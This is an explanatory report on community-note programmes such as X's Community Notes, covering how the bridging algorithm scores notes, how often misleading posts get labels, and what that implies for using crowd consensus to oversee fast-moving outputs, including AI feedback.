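# Limits of Consensus-Based Crowd Annotation as Oversight of Fast-Moving Outputs

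## What is consensus-based crowd annotation?

Consensus-based crowd annotation is a method for correcting misleading content online. Volunteers write short notes that add a correction or missing context to a post, and other volunteers rate those notes. The platform displays a note only if raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) is the largest programme of this kind. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have built or tested their own.

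Researchers call the underlying rule bridging. It ranks items by approval from people who usually disagree with each other, instead of by total approval. Some researchers have proposed using it to train AI models and to check their outputs. X publishes its notes and ratings, so anyone can measure how often such agreement arises there and how long it takes.

### From post to shown note

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* gives an example of the steps. A post on X spread the claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. No credible evidence supports the claim, and a contributor proposed a note refuting it the same day.

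To become a contributor on X, a person needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, 2026). New contributors can only rate notes. They gain points when their rating matches a note's final status and lose points when it doesn't, and they can start writing notes once they have five points. Other users can request a note on a post, and if enough do, X alerts the contributors with the best writing records.

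Every note starts at "Needs More Ratings". At this stage only contributors see it, and they rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note needs at least five ratings to receive any other status, according to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter's own team set out its method. A note that contributors agree is helpful moves to "Currently Rated Helpful", and X then displays it under the post for all users (a "shown note", for short). X tells users that its teams cannot edit notes.

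A note that both sides reject gets the status "Currently Rated Not Helpful". One such rule in the public documentation of Community Notes requires at least three raters on each side of the main line of disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average helpfulness rating must be 0.4 or less on each side, and the mean of the two averages must be 0.3 or less.

Every other note stays at "Needs More Ratings" and counts as unresolved, either because it has had too few raters for any verdict (under-rated) or because it has had enough but they have split along their usual lines (deadlocked). More ratings from the same two camps in the same proportions would not resolve a deadlocked note. Most notes never leave this status. Between January 2021 and January 2025, 87.7% of the notes contributors proposed on X had it, according to research in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a 2026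 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

The word "currently" in the other two names matters because rating continues after a note appears. The Kennedy note reached "Currently Rated Helpful" about three hours after its author proposed it. A Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note was back at "Needs More Ratings" and no longer publicly visible. The timing is consistent with a successful campaign but does not prove that the subscribers' ratings caused the change. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note on Meta's platforms can also disappear and return, but its status locks after two weeks.

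### How the programmes spread

Twitter launched the programme in the United States in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Keith Coleman, a vice president at the company, said that notes would eventually appear publicly "when there is consensus from a broad and diverse set of contributors", according to the Inquirer's *Twitter unveils 'community-driven' effort to fight misinformation*. Wojcik and colleagues counted only 15,368 notes by 2,558 writers in the pilot's first 45 weeks, with about ten ratings per note. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, the programme became Community Notes and opened to users around the world.

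YouTube followed in June 2024 with a pilot in the United States that used the bridging rule but not volunteer raters. According to YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos*, outside evaluators who also assess the company's search results would rate the notes at first, and YouTube would look at having contributors do it later. YouTube's help page *Write notes on videos* still lists the outside evaluators as the raters.

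Meta's change went furthest because notes replaced an existing system. Independent fact-checking organisations had reviewed posts on Facebook and Instagram, but on 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this arrangement in the United States and move to notes, which it initially built on X's open-source algorithm. It still works with fact-checkers in other countries. In September 2026 it began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta has not announced what result would lead it to keep professional fact-checking there.

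TikTok chose to run crowd annotation alongside fact-checking. In April 2025, it announced Footnotes, a bridging-based feature, and confirmed that it would keep working with more than 20 fact-checking organisations (Presser, 2025, *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok*). When writing and rating opened in July, nearly 80,000 US users had qualified as contributors (Presser, 2025, *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*).

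### Why platforms chose agreement

Platforms turned to crowd annotation partly because false claims spread and repeat faster than a limited group of experts can check them, and partly because many people distrust fact-checkers. Wojcik and colleagues cited survey data in which about 70% of Republicans in the United States thought that fact-checkers favour one side. Even a correct verdict does little for readers who dismiss its source. Meta gives a similar reason, saying that it should not be an arbiter of truth. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes the company's wider retreat from moderation partly to fear of retribution from Donald Trump.

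One study reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that users respond better to notes than to flags that simply mark a post as misinformation. But notes contain an explanation and bare flags do not, so we can't tell whether users preferred the explanation or the crowd's involvement. Notes also rely on professional fact-checkers, whom they were meant to do without. About one in twenty notes explicitly cites a fact-checking source.

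Leaving the verdict to a crowd risks letting the largest or best-organised faction win. Verdict reported that Twitter worried from the start about domination by a "simple majority". Birdwatch's early rule still passed a note if 84% of its ratings were helpful, regardless of who was voting, and outside researchers soon pointed out that a coordinated group could exploit this. Partisanship could skew the results even without coordination, since contributors tended to rate notes from their own political side as helpful and notes from the other side as unhelpful.

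Bridging was the answer to this problem. Meta (2025) explains it with three imaginary contributors who rate the same five notes about football videos. Alex and Harshita find all five helpful, and Maria finds none of them helpful. A majority vote would publish all five, but bridging publishes none, because Alex and Harshita have no history of disagreeing with each other. When all three rate a sixth note as helpful, Maria's rating counts for a great deal because her record gave no reason to expect it, and the note is more likely to be published. The real calculation fits a statistical model to the whole history of ratings, but the principle is the same, so even a thousand more people who rate like Alex would add little to a note's chance of publication.

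The protection that stops a faction from pushing a note through alone also lets a large enough faction block one. Mündges objects that this amounts to a partisan veto over accurate notes. Fact-checkers had foreseen this kind of problem. Poynter (2021) quoted Peter Cunliffe-Jones, an adviser to the International Fact-Checking Network, who warned within days of the launch that "agreeing what is and isn't misinformation isn't easy", even inside a single community.

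### Oversight and its three measures

In these programmes, oversight means only noticing a bad output and attaching a correction in time to matter. It does not include deleting the output or punishing its author. Platforms have separate rules for that, and Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. A note on Meta's platforms does not limit how widely a post spreads, whereas a "false" rating from a fact-checker did.

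The correction therefore works only through the people who read it. Mohammadi and colleagues report that, in Twitter's experiments, users who saw a note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or share the post. People who scrolled past the post before the note appeared miss the correction unless the platform notifies them afterwards. Meta notifies some users who had reposted the post, commented on it or asked for a note.

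Three measures capture how well a system performs this task.

**Coverage** is the share of items needing a label that get one. It is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody has a complete list of misleading posts. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as the share of proposed notes that are shown, or the share of posts with at least one proposed note that end up with a shown one. Neither figure includes misleading posts for which nobody wrote a note. Duplicates complicate the count further. Mündges writes that on Meta's platforms every duplicate of a post has to go through the whole process again, while fact-checking labels spread to matching claims automatically. Under Meta's current rules, however, a note can carry over to identical or nearly identical posts within the same app if enough contributors agree that it belongs there.

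**Delay** is the time between when an item is published and when its label appears. It includes the time before anyone writes a note and the time raters take to agree. The three hours in the Kennedy case cover only the second part, so the full delay was longer.

**Precision** is the share of shown labels that are accurate. A platform cannot calculate this from its own ratings, because contributors vote on whether a note is helpful, and Poynter (2025) observes that Community Notes has no separate measure of accuracy. Two camps may both approve of a wrong note, particularly if they share a prejudice. To measure precision, someone outside the system has to check the notes against the facts.

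A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Of 1,000 misleading posts, one system might label 50 within an hour without mistakes, giving it perfect precision, a short delay and 5% coverage. Another might label 900 within a minute but make errors in a third of its labels. Whether the first is better depends on how much harm a wrong label does compared with a missing one. A platform faces a similar trade-off when it sets its threshold for agreement. If it requires broader agreement, fewer notes qualify and those that do tend to take longer, but the designers hope fewer of them will be bad. The Oversight Board notes that low publication rates may reflect thresholds that put quality before volume. A low rate therefore does not prove that the system is malfunctioning, though it still leaves misleading posts unlabeled.

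### From viral posts to AI outputs

Delay matters most for fast-moving outputs, which have most of their effect before a slow reviewer can respond. Viral posts, for example, usually get most of their views in the first hours. An AI chatbot's answer typically reaches only one person, who may act on it within seconds, and no crowd sees it. AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. The harm from these actions may be complete before anybody reads a record of them, and a note added afterwards does not reverse an action such as deleting a file.

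Developers can also intervene earlier, by shaping a model before it produces the output. Researchers have proposed bridging for three parts of that process.

AI feedback is the set of judgments about model outputs, made by people or other models, that developers use to train or correct a model. Often, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. With bridging, an answer would earn credit when raters who usually disagree approve of it, not simply for the number of raters who liked it.

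Developers train a reward model on such judgments so that it can score new outputs by itself. They then train a second model to produce outputs that score highly. A limited set of ratings can therefore influence a vast number of answers that no rater will see, and any flaw in how the ratings were combined affects those answers too. The bridging proposal is to have the reward model predict approval across opposing groups instead of average approval.

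In this setting, a constitution is a written set of principles that developers train an AI model to follow. Members of the public could help draft one by voting on candidate principles, and those that win support across groups would go into the text. Polis, an online platform for public consultation, already supports this kind of vote. It sorts participants into clusters by their votes and promotes the statements on which the clusters agree. Wojcik and colleagues list it among earlier systems related to Birdwatch's algorithm.

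In all three uses, the raters can finish their work before the model answers anyone. Waiting a day for them to agree may do little harm to a training project, although the same delay can make a note on a viral post nearly useless.

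## How does the algorithm decide that opposing groups agree?

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter had no information about contributors' politics when they designed the bridging algorithm. They worked from a table of past ratings, with a row for each rater and a column for each note. The algorithm infers from this table which raters usually disagree, then finds the notes they approve of anyway. It does this with matrix factorisation, a technique best known for its use in recommender systems to predict which films or products a customer will like.

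A "helpful" rating enters the table as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. Later versions count "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. Most cells are empty because each person rates only a few notes. Half the notes in the pilot had four ratings or fewer, so the team left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.

### The four parts of a rating

The model predicts each rating by adding four terms:

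predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The first term, μ, is a single number for the whole table that reflects how readily raters in general find notes helpful. The rater intercept adjusts for leniency. Someone who marks almost every note as helpful has a high rater intercept, so their approval is weak evidence about any particular note.

The product at the end represents viewpoint. The rater factor places a person on the main line of disagreement, and the note factor places the note on the same line. The model predicts a more favourable rating if the two factors have the same sign and a less favourable one if their signs differ. For a note with a factor of 0.5, the prediction goes up by 0.5 for a rater at +1 and down by 0.5 for a rater at −1. For a note with a factor of 0, the rater's viewpoint does not change the prediction.

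The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. A recommender system would use all four terms to predict what one person will like. Community Notes uses only the note intercept, so each note gets one score for all readers.

The algorithm has no preset topic of disagreement and instead finds the single dimension that best explains the ratings. Which end of that dimension is positive and which is negative is arbitrary. In American data, the dimension may look like left against right, but Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, warn against reading the factors as direct measures of political ideology, because they may also capture other disagreements.

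Wojcik and colleagues tried giving each rater and note a second factor, but this reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one factor and expected to add more as the programme grew. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) had some 35 million ratings and used 200 dimensions to compare raters, but the algorithm they reproduced from X's code still had one. With a single dimension, a note can score well if raters at both ends of it like the note, even if the note divides people on something else, such as religion or nationality.

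### Why intercepts carry a larger penalty

To fit the model, a computer searches for the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings. It takes the difference between each prediction and the actual rating, squares it, and adds up the squares. It then adjusts all the values step by step to make the total smaller.

A close fit to the ratings is not enough to separate a good note from a partisan favourite. Suppose μ is 0.3 and only raters with a factor of +1 have rated a note, all of them as helpful. Their ratings are 0.7 higher than μ. A note intercept of 0.7 and a note factor of 0 would explain this perfectly, and would mean that the note appeals to everyone. An intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.7 would explain it just as well, but would mean that the note appeals to one side.

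Wojcik and colleagues deal with this by adding penalties to the total error. For each rating, the penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept (including μ) plus 0.03 times the square of each factor. An intercept is therefore penalized five times as heavily as a factor of the same size, so viewpoint explains as much of the ratings as possible. In the one-sided case above, if μ and the rater factors are held fixed, the best fit gives the note a factor of 0.57 and an intercept of only 0.11. If both penalties were 0.03, the intercept would be 0.34.

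The note intercept rises once raters from the other side also approve, because the note factor cannot explain approval from both sides. The team chose this imbalance to favor precision over coverage, since showing poor notes seemed riskier for the community and the company's reputation than missing good ones.

"Opposing groups agree" is a slight simplification. Raters with a factor near 0 belong to neither group, and the model cannot attribute their approval to viewpoint. If ten such raters and nobody else found a note helpful, the basic model would give it an intercept of 0.61, even though no opposing raters had agreed.

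### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest without penalties. Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater has average leniency (a rater intercept of 0), and every rater is at either +1 or −1. The best prediction for each side is then that side's average rating.

Note A has the approval of 80% of the raters on each side, which gives two equations:

0.8 = 0.3 + note intercept + note factor

0.8 = 0.3 + note intercept − note factor

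The only solution is an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0.

For Note B, all 90 raters on the plus side choose "helpful" and all 10 on the minus side choose "not helpful":

1.0 = 0.3 + note intercept + note factor

0.0 = 0.3 + note intercept − note factor

Adding the two equations gives an intercept of 0.2, and the factor is 0.5. With a display threshold of 0.40, X would show Note A and leave Note B unresolved, although B has 90% raw approval and A has 80%. Birdwatch's earlier 84% rule would have shown B and held back A.

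In this simplified setting, the note intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus μ, regardless of how many raters each side has. Adding 900 approving raters on the plus side would raise Note B's raw approval to 99% but leave its intercept at 0.2. Restoring the penalties, with μ and the rater factors fixed, lowers the intercepts to about 0.43 for A (if the sides are equal in size) and 0.17 for B, which doesn't change the outcome.

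The average can hide a difference between the sides. If everyone on one side and 60% on the other approve of Note C, its intercept is 0.5, the same as Note A's. Without penalties, approval on the second side could fall to 40% before the intercept dropped below the threshold, so a note can pass even though most raters on one side did not find it helpful.

A low intercept is also ambiguous. If half of each side approves of Note D, it gets an intercept of 0.2, the same as Note B, even though both sides find D mediocre but disagree about B. The note factor, which is 0 for D and 0.5 for B, distinguishes the two cases, so Chuai and colleagues treat it as a measure of how polarised a note's ratings are.

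### From score to displayed note

In the original design, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 became "Currently Rated Helpful", one at −0.08 or below became "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and everything in between stayed at "Needs More Ratings". Community Notes publishes its code and updates the public copy whenever it changes the scoring, so any list of rules describes the system at a particular date. In late 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) still gave the 0.40 threshold as the basic criterion, along with a requirement that the note factor lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

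The second condition, a polarisation filter, matters when raters sit closer to the middle than in the example above. With raters at +0.5 and −0.5, a note that 100% of one side and 45% of the other find helpful has an intercept of 0.425, which is high enough. The filter still blocks the note because its factor of 0.55 is too high.

In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed, twice the minimum for a "not helpful" verdict. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at X's parent company, found in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 54% of unresolved notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had enough ratings to be eligible but still failed to qualify, either because the opposing camps disagreed or because neither was enthusiastic.

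The algorithm fits the model twice, and the second round counts only raters who pass certain filters. After the first round, the algorithm compares each rater's early ratings with the provisional verdicts. In the 2022 design, at least 66% had to match. The comparison included only notes with a provisional "helpful" or "not helpful" verdict, so raters weren't excluded for taking a side on a deadlocked note. Raters who had written notes also needed a good writing record. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings.

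A later version of the guide, Community Notes' *contributor scores*, keeps the minimum of ten ratings per person and still removes contributors with low scores to limit the influence of careless or malicious raters. But the scores measure agreement with the algorithm's first verdict, so a careful rater who is often right when the crowd is wrong would also be removed.

**Objections to accuracy.** Raters who find a note unhelpful can select a reason, such as "Incorrect". According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), the algorithm identifies notes that receive this tag from raters who would not be predicted to use it. Such a note needs a higher score to be displayed, and the algorithm blocks it if the signal is strong enough. A separate calculation checks whether raters agree that a note is abusive or harassing.

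X runs the same model several times on different slices of the ratings and then reconciles the results. The Core model covers regions where the programme is well established, the Expansion model covers regions where it is newer, and further models cover particular topics. X does not apply the rater filter to the topic models because it would leave them with too little data. A note that passes the main model may have to wait for more ratings if the estimate from its topic model is still too uncertain.

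Every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes before it appears. A separate statistical model then estimates whether the note is likely to lose its status again, using the mix of ratings from each side, sudden bursts of ratings and the reception of other notes on the same post. According to Community Notes, a poor forecast can delay display by up to 180 minutes, but the main model still determines whether the note appears. X introduced the wait to stop notes from appearing briefly and then vanishing. In Chuai and colleagues' data, 30.2% of shown notes later disappeared.

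Statuses on X eventually stop changing, as they do on Meta's platforms. X calls this step status stabilisation and, in December 2024, began applying it to statuses decided by its Expansion model.

X has since added a defence against coordinated voting, according to a Community Notes announcement. It looks for notes that score significantly lower among randomly sampled raters than among raters overall. This addresses a weakness in the original set-up: people mostly rated notes they came across while using Twitter, so a post author's followers were especially likely to rate notes on that author's posts. Another announcement introduces an experimental "Gaussian Model" that could surface many more notes, initially for a random test group. This is probably the November 2025 scoring pilot that a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) attributes to criticism of the programme's slowness.

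The status FIRM_REJECT is harder to interpret. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of seven months of public data, describes the status as blocking sharply polarised notes. By its account, a note can have dozens of mostly positive ratings and still remain at "Needs More Ratings" because its support comes from one side. But elsewhere R Street attributes one-sided support to only one side having rated the note at all. Such a note may still pass, unlike one that the other side has rejected, which is deadlocked. X's guide also describes blocks on other grounds, such as "Incorrect" tags. The number of notes with FIRM_REJECT status is therefore not a reliable count of deadlocked notes.

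### The max-min rule

There is a much simpler way to reward agreement across groups if the groups are known in advance. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, define max-min agreement as follows. For each item, calculate the share of people in each group who approve of it. The lowest of these shares is the item's score:

max-min score = lowest approval rate in any group

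The item with the highest score comes first. Earlier projects had used the same measure to draft policies for AI models with public input. If the groups are the two sides of the worked example, the rules compare like this (raw approval for Notes C and D assumes sides of equal size):

| Note | Approval, plus side | Approval, minus side | Raw approval | Note intercept | Note factor | Max-min score |
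|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| C | 100% | 60% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |

Both rules put Note A ahead of Note B. They differ on Note C because, under max-min, extra enthusiasm on one side cannot make up for doubts on the other. They also differ on the two weakest notes, which have the same intercept but max-min scores of 50% and 0%.

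Max-min is easier to explain and check, but someone has to choose the groups and know who belongs to each. It is also sensitive to small groups, since one person changing their mind in a group of ten moves approval by ten percentage points. Adding groups can lower an item's score but never raise it.

Konya and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for common ground among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. No participant could vote on every statement, so software predicted the missing votes. With groups defined by age, gender, religiosity and other traits, one mistaken prediction for one subgroup could eliminate a statement that bridged the main divide. The researchers therefore kept statements that did well on either max-min or the Community Notes model, where doing well meant a high intercept and a factor close to 0. Participants then voted on statements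 that a language model had distilled from this pool, and the final set had at least 84% agreement on every side. But the participants were already committed to peacebuilding, so they probably had more common ground than the raters of a typical political post.

### What the score measures

A high note intercept means that people found a note helpful more often than their leniency and viewpoints would predict. Twitter's surveys offer some evidence that a high intercept identifies notes with broad appeal. In December 2021, respondents who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than respondents who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans rated the matrix factorisation notes about ten percentage points more helpful than notes from the baseline methods, and Democrats rated them about three points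 more helpful.

But the team had used that survey to choose among competing algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%. The new survey also included notes somewhat below the display threshold, which may be part of why the reduction was smaller. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did.

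Bertani and colleagues compared the programme before and after it adopted bridging on 28 February 2022. After the change, the two camps in the estimated rater factors became less distinct, even among contributors active in both periods. The factors thus describe how people rate under a given set of rules and can shift when the rules change. The study has weaker evidence that the quality of notes improved. Ten independent evaluators scored a random sample of notes, and the average was higher for notes from after the change (28.8) than for notes from before it (15.5), but with 80 notes from each period, the difference was not statistically significant.

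Accuracy affects the note intercept only if raters notice it and care about it, so the intercept is not a measure of truth. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that a well-sourced note can fail because it is clumsy or sounds combative, and that a poorly sourced one can succeed by appealing to what people already assume. Even the check for "Incorrect" tags relies on raters' opinions. Wojcik and colleagues also concede that the algorithm needs at least a few people on each side who can agree. In an extreme case, it might identify good notes only on trivial topics, although they reported that in practice it found good notes on contentious political and health topics.

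The formula also has no term for how many people are seeing the post, how fast it is spreading or what harm might result if they believe it. A note correcting a dangerous medicine dose on a post with a million views must reach the same 0.40 threshold, and wait the same half hour, as a note about a mislabelled holiday photo.

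## How often does a misleading post get a label?

Published success rates for crowd-written notes range from 3% to more than 20%, largely because some researchers count proposed notes, others count posts with at least one proposed note, and others count posts that someone outside the system has judged false.

Suppose there are 100 false posts. Contributors write 90 notes on 50 of them, and the platform shows nine of the notes as labels on eight posts. The platform has shown 10% of the notes, and 16% of the posts with notes have a label. But only 8% of all the false posts have one, which is the figure that matters to someone scrolling past them.

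### Share of proposed notes

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed all 1.76 million notes in X's public dataset from January 2021 to March 2025, which were written in 55 languages. X published 7.1% of the English notes and 4.7% of the Spanish ones. The English rate fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the Spanish rate rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

DDIA downloaded the data in mid-March 2025, when the newest notes could still change status, so the 4.9% is probably a little too low. But *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had already been broadly falling since May 2024. The most prolific English-language contributor was apparently a bot that wrote more than 43,000 notes about crypto scams, of which X published 3.1%. Leaving it out would raise the English rate by less than 0.2 percentage points,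 so spam doesn't explain why that rate is low.

Other studies put the share of notes that X shows at about 8 to 12%. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es found that X published 8.3% of the nearly 1.2 million notes submitted in 2024, according to heise online's *Fact checkers accelerate Community Notes on X*. In R Street Institute's more recent data, X showed 40,791 of the 423,915 notes that people and AI writers proposed between September 2025 and March 2026, or 9.6%. Excluding the 7.5% of notes that were too new to have a status raises the share to 10.4%.

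Much of the remaining spread comes from differences in definition. Chuai and colleagues counted every note that had ever appeared, which gave 10.0% of the 437,396 notes in their data from November 2022 to July 2024. Counting only notes that stayed up would have given 7.0%. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, report that 11.5% of about 1.8 million notes reached agreement. That figure must include notes that raters agreed to reject, because all the other notes were unresolved. The highest figure, 12.0%, comes from *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), but it is an average of daily rates, so a quiet day counts as much as a busy one.

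The rate may have dropped since R Street's study. Miller and colleagues don't give an overall rate for June 2026, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. X's own AI note writer got a note shown on about 9% of the posts where it proposed one. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes but 52% of all shown notes, so its rate was above average, and the rate for all writers together was roughly 7%.

### Share of noted posts

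A misleading post needs only one good note, so the percentage of proposed notes that X shows can understate how often such posts get labeled. If contributors propose five notes on a post and X shows the best one, the post is labeled even though 80% of its notes were never shown.

Counting posts, 134,060 of the 1,275,069 with at least one proposed note had a published note, or 10.5%, in data downloaded on 1 July 2025. These totals come from adding up the four cells of a table by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, who wanted to know whether posts that someone had flagged as not needing a note were less likely to get one.

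In the older dataset from Chuai and colleagues, 35,265 of 233,908 noted posts (15.1%) displayed a note at some point. Only 10.9% had a note that stayed up, which is close to the newer figure. Counting posts rather than notes raises the rate less than one might expect, because most noted posts have only one or two proposed notes, and usually none passes.

Both figures also leave out posts that nobody wrote a note for. X's request button, which lets ordinary users ask for a note, gives some idea of how many there are. *Request a Note* (2025) found that contributors had proposed a note on 52,862 of the requested posts, or 53.6%. The odds of a note being proposed were 28.6% lower for political posts than for other posts. A request shows that a user wanted a correction or more context, but it doesn't prove that the post is misleading.

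### Share of false posts

To include posts without any proposed note, researchers have to collect false posts themselves. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) did this in *The trust-consensus paradox* for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They gathered 50 widely shared posts on X with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in autumn 2024. Together the posts had more than 111 million views, and X showed a note on five of them.

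They also collected 50 posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% of these posts displayed a note.

Posts in the two samples went unlabelled for different reasons. About half of the unlabelled posts about the hurricane had a proposed note that did not pass, and the other half had none. Only about 15% of the unlabelled posts about the shooting had a proposed note. Nobody had written a note for more than 30 of the 50 posts in that sample, so no change to the rating rule could have led to a label on them.

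NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked for posts on X that made false claims about the 2026 midterm elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 93.1% of the false claims had no note and 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. One post falsely said that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification.

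Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, used posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. This allows a comparison between platforms:

| False posts | Platform | Share with a shown note |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes Helene and Milton, 2024 (50 posts) | X | 10% |
| Identity of Trump's attacker, 2024 (50 posts) | X | just over 20% |
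| US midterm elections, 2026 (about 188 posts) | X | 6.9% |
| Fact-checked by AFP's US bureau since April 2025 | X | 20.5% |
| Fact-checked by AFP's US bureau since April 2025 | Instagram | 3.0% |

None of these is a random sample of all false posts, and nobody knows how to draw one. The two samples of 50 are also small. Even if the hurricane posts had been chosen at random, five labels out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 21%. The AFP posts may do better on X partly because a published fact-check gives note writers a source to cite. All five figures cover prominent claims that professionals chose to examine, so they are weak evidence about scams, fake advertisements and mislabelled videos, which contributors also correct.

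A Meta spokesperson made a similar point in reply to Mantzarlis, saying that notes now label twice as many posts per day as the old fact-checking programme did in the United States, and that Meta's system is younger than X's and needs time. Contributors may well be correcting different things from AFP. Still, the unlabelled Instagram posts included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud, which are hard to dismiss as minor.

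### What Meta's numbers leave out

Meta reported in September 2026 that its US programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced over 50,000 notes in about a year and a half. More than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Mündges points out that the programme published only one note for every 28 people who signed up.

Meta and X show similar numbers of notes, even though Meta's programme reaches far fewer of the posts that AFP has debunked. Meta shows about 240 notes a day, according to a spokesperson cited in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026). R Street's data imply about 200 a day on X. Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, counted nearly 61,000 on X between September 2025 and May 2026, or roughly 230 a day. X's figures are worldwide, while Meta's covers three platforms in the United States only.

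Mantzarlis collected 6,519 shown notes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms, from 4 October to 3 November 2026. He used a language model to sort them by subject and agreed with its decisions in 90% of the cases he checked. About a quarter (1,669) were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta used to exempt from fact-checking. Many others added unnecessary context or an opinion instead of checking a fact, so the number of shown notes overstates the number of corrections.

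Mantzarlis had to gather the notes from a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard, which links to only about 40 shown notes from the previous 24 hours. Meta doesn't publish the notes that failed, the ratings or the history of each note's status. The Oversight Board said in March 2026 that Meta had promised to release data "on par" with X's, but Meta declined to tell Mantzarlis what it plans. Without the failed notes, outsiders can't calculate what share of proposed notes are shown on Meta's platforms, or what share of posts with proposed notes end up with one shown. They also can't tell whether notes fail because too few people rate them or because the raters don't agree.

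The claim that notes have doubled the output of fact-checkers is hard to interpret for the same reason. Mündges found that Meta attached fact-checking labels to 49.34 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025, or about 135,000 a day. If 240 notes a day were twice the number of posts labelled under the old US programme, that programme would have labelled about 120 a day, roughly a thousandth of the European rate. Meta is more likely comparing notes with individual fact-checks and leaving out the copies its software then labelled automatically.

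### Under-rated or deadlocked?

Researchers can use X's data to study why notes fail. If a note has too few ratings, more raters could help, as could a better way of directing existing raters to it. A note on which raters are split would need new wording or evidence that persuades the side that rejected it, or a different rule for approving notes.

In one deadlock over the Los Angeles mayoral election, a post with 4.6 million views falsely claimed that a challenger had received none of 24,000 votes. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI writers proposed more than 50 notes against the claim, and that X showed none of them even though they had plenty of ratings. More raters would probably not have helped.

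It is less clear how common such cases are. R Street classed only 31% of unresolved AI-written notes (7,040 of 22,499) as having too few ratings. It attributed the other 15,459 to the FIRM_REJECT status, which it takes as a sign of polarisation. By contrast, in a count by Miller and colleagues, from X's team, 54% of all unresolved notes had fewer than ten ratings. R Street's figures suggest that the main obstacle is disagreement, while the X team's figure suggests that it is a shortage of ratings.

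The two figures measure different things. R Street looked only at AI-written notes, which made up about 7% of all notes in its data. Miller and colleagues included notes by all writers but left out deleted notes, and X's own AI writer deletes many of its weaker notes, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

The definitions differ too. Miller and colleagues counted ratings, whereas R Street relied on FIRM_REJECT, which also covers notes that aren't deadlocked. A note with eight ratings, all from one side, would have too few ratings under the first definition and could count as blocked under the second. R Street's figures therefore probably overstate deadlock. The remaining 46% in the data from X's team is also too high an estimate of deadlock, because it includes notes that neither side much liked.

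**Notes that can never appear.** Contributors can write notes that defend a post as "not misleading", often in reply to someone else's correction. Since 2022, X has not allowed these notes to reach "helpful" status, so they stay unresolved however well people rate them (*Fact-check?*, 2026). In R Street's data, they made up 17.6% of human-written notes, or about 69,000 notes in seven months. They could account for as much as a fifth of all unresolved notes. Excluding them from the total raises the share of notes shown from 9.6% to 11.5%.

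### How much would more ratings help?

The shortage of ratings has grown in at least some parts of the programme. DDIA found that 8% of English notes from 2024 had never received a rating, compared with 17% of those from early 2025. Some of the increase may reflect how new the 2025 notes were. DDIA's Spanish figures are less reliable, because it reports 58,859 unrated notes as 15% of the total, but 15% of its 165,000 Spanish notes would be about 25,000.

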